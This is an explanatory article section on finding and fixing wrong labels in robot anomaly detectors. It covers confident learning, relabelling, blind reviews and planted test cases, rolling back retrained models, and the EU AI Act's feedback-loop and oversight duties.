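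Annotators can also disagree about which category an anomaly belongs to. If a cube falls just as the gripper releases it over the target, one person may call it a drop and another a failed placement. This disagreement doesn't affect a detector that only has to raise an alarm.

The perfect score for whole runs may partly reflect the researchers' memory of which runs went wrong, since they had recorded the runs themselves and caused some of the failures on purpose. Even if memory played no part, perfect agreement on 50 runs would be consistent with disagreement on up to about 6% of runs in general.

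### Confident learning, step by step

Labelling everything again is too expensive for most robotics teams, so researchers have developed software that picks out suspicious labels. The best-known method is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang published in 2021. For a detector with two labels, it works like this:

1. Split the labelled data into, say, five parts. Train five models, each on four parts, and have each model predict the part it hasn't seen. No model can then have memorised the label it is checking.
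2. Take all cases labelled "anomaly" and average the probability of an anomaly that the models give them. This average becomes the threshold for "anomaly". Do the same for "normal".
3. Count the cases labelled "normal" whose probability of an anomaly reaches the "anomaly" threshold. These are probably wrong dismissals. Count probable wrong confirmations in the same way.
4. Use the counts to estimate how many labels of each kind are wrong, then remove or recheck about that many, starting with the most suspicious.

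Because the thresholds come from the data, the method also works with a model that rarely gives high probabilities. If cases labelled "anomaly" get an average anomaly probability of only 0.3, a dismissed alarm with 0.35 is suspicious, even though "normal" is still the more probable label. For the last step, *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) lists pruning rules that work by class, by estimated noise rate or by both.

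*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) tested confident learning on small everyday pictures, with labelling errors made by people or added at random. In the main tests, where the random errors affected up to 60% of labels, the AUROC for separating wrong labels from correct ones was between 0.967 and 0.998, and 92% to 97% of the flagged labels were wrong. The method's estimate of the total number of errors was less reliable, ranging from 70% to 101% of the true figure. On a harder set with 41.3% wrong labels, the AUROC fell to 0.925 and the method estimated that 34.7% of labels were wrong. In another test with about 20% wrong labels, only 76% of the flagged labels were wrong.

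Precision falls further when wrong labels are rare. Suppose a method flags 90% of wrong labels and 2% of correct ones. If 20% of all labels are wrong, 92% of its flags are right. The patrol robot's operator in the earlier examples dismissed 494 alarms, 9 of them wrongly. The same method would flag about 8 of the wrong dismissals and 10 of the correct ones, so fewer than half of its flags would be right. It would still be very useful, because rechecking about 18 images would uncover nearly all the wrong dismissals.

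Results from everyday pictures may not carry over to such unbalanced data. *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data* (2026) notes that how well these methods work depends heavily on how rare a class is, which features the data have and what kind of errors people make.

A team may not need to spend time training five models. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, compared many ways of scoring labels and found that none was best everywhere. The most reliable one trains a single model on all the data and relies on the tendency of networks to learn common patterns first and memorise wrong labels later. It averages the model's predictions over the whole of training, then measures how far the strongest competing class is ahead of the assigned one. The comparison gave every method the correct number of wrong labels, which a robotics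 team wouldn't know.

Real errors are also harder to find than artificial ones. Penquitt and colleagues tried three specialised programs on the errors from their audit. All three did worse than a simple list of objects that a detector had found but the old labels lacked, sorted by the detector's confidence. At its best setting, the list contained 62% of the errors in KITTI, and 57% of its entries were real errors. In Cityscapes, it contained 44% of the errors, and only 28% of its entries were real.

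### When the model has learned the mistake

All these methods look for labels that are unlikely according to a model. If people make the same mistake often enough, the model learns it and no longer rates the wrong labels as unlikely.

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports an audit of RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, such as letters and invoices. Seven students spent about two years checking every page against written criteria, which the original collection had lacked. They found that about 10.5% of all labels were wrong, and 31% of those in the "letter" category. Most of the pages they moved from "letter" to another category were memos.

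Some pages contain only a notice that the image isn't available online. They fit none of the categories, but most are labelled "advertisement". The researchers trained 45 classifiers on the original labels and tested them on 54 of these notices from the test set. Every classifier classified all 54 as advertisements, including 11 that had other labels. A program that looks for disagreement between classifiers and labels would flag those 11 and accept the other 43, although all 54 labels are wrong.

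A similar error on a robot could be worse. In the earlier example of thin wires across a corridor, the operator overlooked 70% of the real hazards, so the classifier gave such images only a 27% chance of showing an anomaly. Her few correct "anomaly" labels therefore look more suspicious than her many wrong "normal" ones. Automatically deleting the most suspicious labels would remove the only examples from which the detector could learn to recognise wires.

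Even human checks can underestimate errors like these. Larson and Leach had earlier estimated an error rate of 8.1% from a random sample of 16,000 pages. The full review of the same part of the collection, counted the same way, gave 9.0%, a difference that chance alone doesn't explain. They suggest that reviewers notice some patterns only when they see many pages of the same kind. A robotics team could apply this by showing a reviewer all the dismissed alarms from one place, or of one type, together.

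### Using the surroundings as a second source

Checking a label against other things in the scene avoids depending only on the classifier. *Exploiting Context for Robustness to Label Noise in Active Learning* (Paul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that starts with a batch of correctly labelled images and records which objects usually appear in which kind of room. When an annotator labels a new image "bedroom", the program compares the objects it detects with those it would expect there. A bed and a lamp fit the label, but a car doesn't. If the label fits the objects much worse than other labels would, the program discards it and trains on the rest.

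The researchers tested the program with 10% to 50% of the labels wrong. With 10% wrong, 28% of the labels that the program removed from room pictures were wrong. This is better than the 10% expected from random removal, but most of the removed labels were still correct. With half the labels wrong, the figure was 71%. The program did better on videos of activities and on scientific papers linked by citations, where the figure was 55% or 56% at the lowest error rate and over 80% at the highest. In these tests, the researchers also told the program how many labels to remove.

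A robot has more sources of this kind than a photograph does. If an operator dismisses an alarm about a blocked passage but the robot then takes a detour, the dismissal is worth rechecking. Discarding labels automatically would be risky, however, because a real anomaly often doesn't fit its surroundings.

### Asking about old labels again

*Deep Active Re-Labeling* (Forhad and Shi, 2026) keeps the suspicious cases and asks for their labels again. The program divides a fixed number of questions between new images and images that already have a label. In an early test, it used 20% of the questions to recheck old labels.

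The program uses two scores to choose which old labels to recheck. One measures how close an image lies to the boundary between classes, and the other measures how poorly its label fits the labels of similar images. The first score counts more in early rounds, and the second gains weight later. The same annotator then labels the chosen images again, up to three times per image.

With 30% of answers wrong, accuracy late in training was 95% on handwritten digits, compared with 88% when the program chose old labels at random. The figures were 74% and 69% for pictures of clothing, and 47% and 43% for everyday pictures. The methods hardly differed with 10% wrong answers, but the advantage was clear with 50%.

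The researchers also simulated an annotator who confuses similar digits, such as 1 and 7. After 50 rounds, accuracy was 70.1% without relabelling, 84.9% with their method and 83.7% with ActiveLab, an existing method that also rechecks old labels. Relabelling therefore helped, but the choice between the two methods mattered less, as ActiveLab was ahead after 25 and 35 rounds.

Forhad and Shi support their method with a formula for the chance that an annotator mislabels the same image several times. The formula treats the mistakes as independent, but an operator who doesn't recognise a thin wire today probably won't recognise it next week. Even if her mistakes are independent, replacing her old answer with a new one doesn't make the label more reliable.

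On the patrol robot, this could make the labels worse. Suppose the operator looks again at all 494 dismissed alarms, with the same error rates as before and mistakes independent of her earlier ones. She would correct about 8 of the 9 wrong dismissals but also turn about 10 of the 485 correct ones into wrong confirmations. If she looked only at the 18 suspicious images from the example above, she would correct about 7 labels and probably introduce no new errors. When two answers differ, asking a third person is therefore safer than keeping the newer answer.

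### Checks that don't depend on the model

A blind second review can find errors that the model has learned. A second person judges a random sample of dismissed alarms without seeing the first answer or the detector's score. If a share e of the dismissals is wrong, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one wrong dismissal is

1 − (1 − e)^n.

With e at 1.8%, as on the patrol robot, rechecking 165 images from a large store gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error. For a single round with only 494 dismissals, about 140 rechecks are enough, because the sample then covers a good part of the total. Both figures assume that the second person recognises every error. If she recognises 70% of them, she needs to check about 236 images from a large store.

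Finding one error shows that errors exist, but not how common they are. To estimate an error rate of 1.8% to within half a percentage point, a team needs to recheck about 2,700 labels, probably over many rounds.

Planting test cases is a way to measure an operator's accuracy with less work. The team adds images with known answers to her normal queue without telling her which they are. If she wrongly dismisses 10% of real anomalies, planting 29 gives a 95% chance of catching at least one wrong dismissal. But planting only anomalies would make them more common than usual, and people miss fewer anomalies when they are common. To keep the usual mix, the team would also have to plant about 160 false alarms. Over five rounds, the planted anomalies and false alarms together would add 38 images per round, or about 6% more work.

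The known answers for planted cases should come from an inspection or from what happened later, not from the detector. The cases should include difficult images, or the operator will look more reliable than she is. Planted cases also give separate rates for wrong dismissals and wrong confirmations, and the corrections for label noise need both.

Random checks for missed anomalies need many more images. About 0.1% of the patrol robot's unflagged images show an anomaly, so a random sample needs about 2,800 images to have a 95% chance of including at least one anomaly. At 94 images per round, this takes 30 rounds.

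The reviewer may also overlook some anomalies. If she finds only half of the anomalies planted among the unflagged images, the team can double its estimate of how many the detector missed. That correction is valid only if the planted anomalies are about as hard to see as the real ones.

The team needs a held-out set to judge each update, since accuracy can rise on reviewed images while falling on new ones. For this set, a few hundred cases that two people have judged independently, with an inspection to settle disagreements, would probably be more useful than thousands of ordinary operator answers.

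### Undoing a wrong label

Finding a wrong label doesn't remove its effect on the detector. To undo that effect, a team has to know which versions of the detector were trained on the label. It should record who gave each label and when, what the labeller could see, which version of the detector was running, and whether the label came from an alarm, a takeover or a random check. It should also keep every version of the detector with a list of the data that trained it. Engineers call this history provenance.

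How hard the repair is depends on what the label changed.

| What the label changed | How to undo it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm threshold | Recalculate it without the label | Nothing in the threshold itself |
| Library of normal images | Delete every entry that came from the image | Effects on entries added or discarded later |
| Classifier trained afresh each round | Train it again without the label | Nothing in the new model |
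| Network that each round trains further | Return to the version before the label and repeat the later updates without it | Nothing, if the team kept that version and all later data |

A library like that of Abbas and colleagues is the easiest learned detector to repair, provided that each entry records its source image. The team can then delete the entries that came from a mislabelled image. Deletion isn't a perfect repair, because the wrong entries may have led the software to reject correct ones that looked too similar to them, or to discard others to make room. The team can avoid this by rebuilding the library from the original images and replaying every correction except the wrong one. This should be quick because it requires no network training.

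A wrong label may have changed every weight in a trained network a little, and no weight corresponds to that label alone. Training the network further on the corrected label may help, but it isn't guaranteed to remove the old influence. To reduce the amount of retraining, a team can split the training data into parts, train a separate model on each and combine their answers. The team then has to retrain only the model that was trained on the wrong label. This works better for common images than for rare anomalies, because each model gets only a few examples of the anomalies.

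Rolling back to an earlier version of the detector is the fastest response to a bad update, but it loses everything useful the detector has learned since that version. If the wrong label stays in the store, the next update will bring the error back.

The wrong label may also have led to others. Suppose an operator dismisses a crack in round 3, and the updated detector then raises no alarm for five similar cracks in round 4. If the system stores unflagged images as normal, deleting the first label leaves five wrong ones behind. The team could find them by running the detector from before round 3 on all images that later versions did not flag, and having a person check any new alarms. This works only if the older detector recognises the cracks.

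If planted cases show that one operator is unreliable, the team can train a second detector without her labels and compare the two on the held-out set. The team should repeat the training several times, because a network's results also vary with its random starting point. Removing all her labels can also do harm, for example by taking away most of the detector's examples of dark corridors if she works nights. It would be better to have someone else relabel her cases, starting with the dismissals.

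### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act will make some of this a legal duty for high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go into service. Under Article 15, their developers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and take suitable measures against such "feedback loops". A detector creates this kind of loop, for example, when it misses an anomaly and stores it as normal.

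Under Article 14, the makers of a high-risk system must enable the people who supervise it to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name, to disregard or override the system's output, and to stop the system. Neither article sets a maximum error rate or the number of labels a company must recheck. Operators who are aware of automation bias can still be affected by it, so a company that only warns them will not know whether the warning worked.

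These duties cover only some robots. A system can count as high-risk because of its use, for example as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A robot whose gauge readings help keep a gas plant safe might qualify, but one that reports overflowing bins probably wouldn't. A system can also count as high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift, that needs an independent safety assessment under other EU laws.

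The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force in July 2026, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most industrial robots are machinery, and lawmakers argued over whether the AI Act or the EU's Machinery Regulation should govern AI in machines. A manufacturer therefore needs to check which law sets its duties before it relies on the 2028 date.

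It is also unclear which detectors "continue to learn". A detector with a library that changes whenever an operator presses a button clearly does. A company that retrains its detector in the office and releases a fixed version every month could argue that its detector does not, although operators' mistakes still reach the next version. If the system is high-risk, Article 10 would still require training data that are, as far as possible, free of errors.
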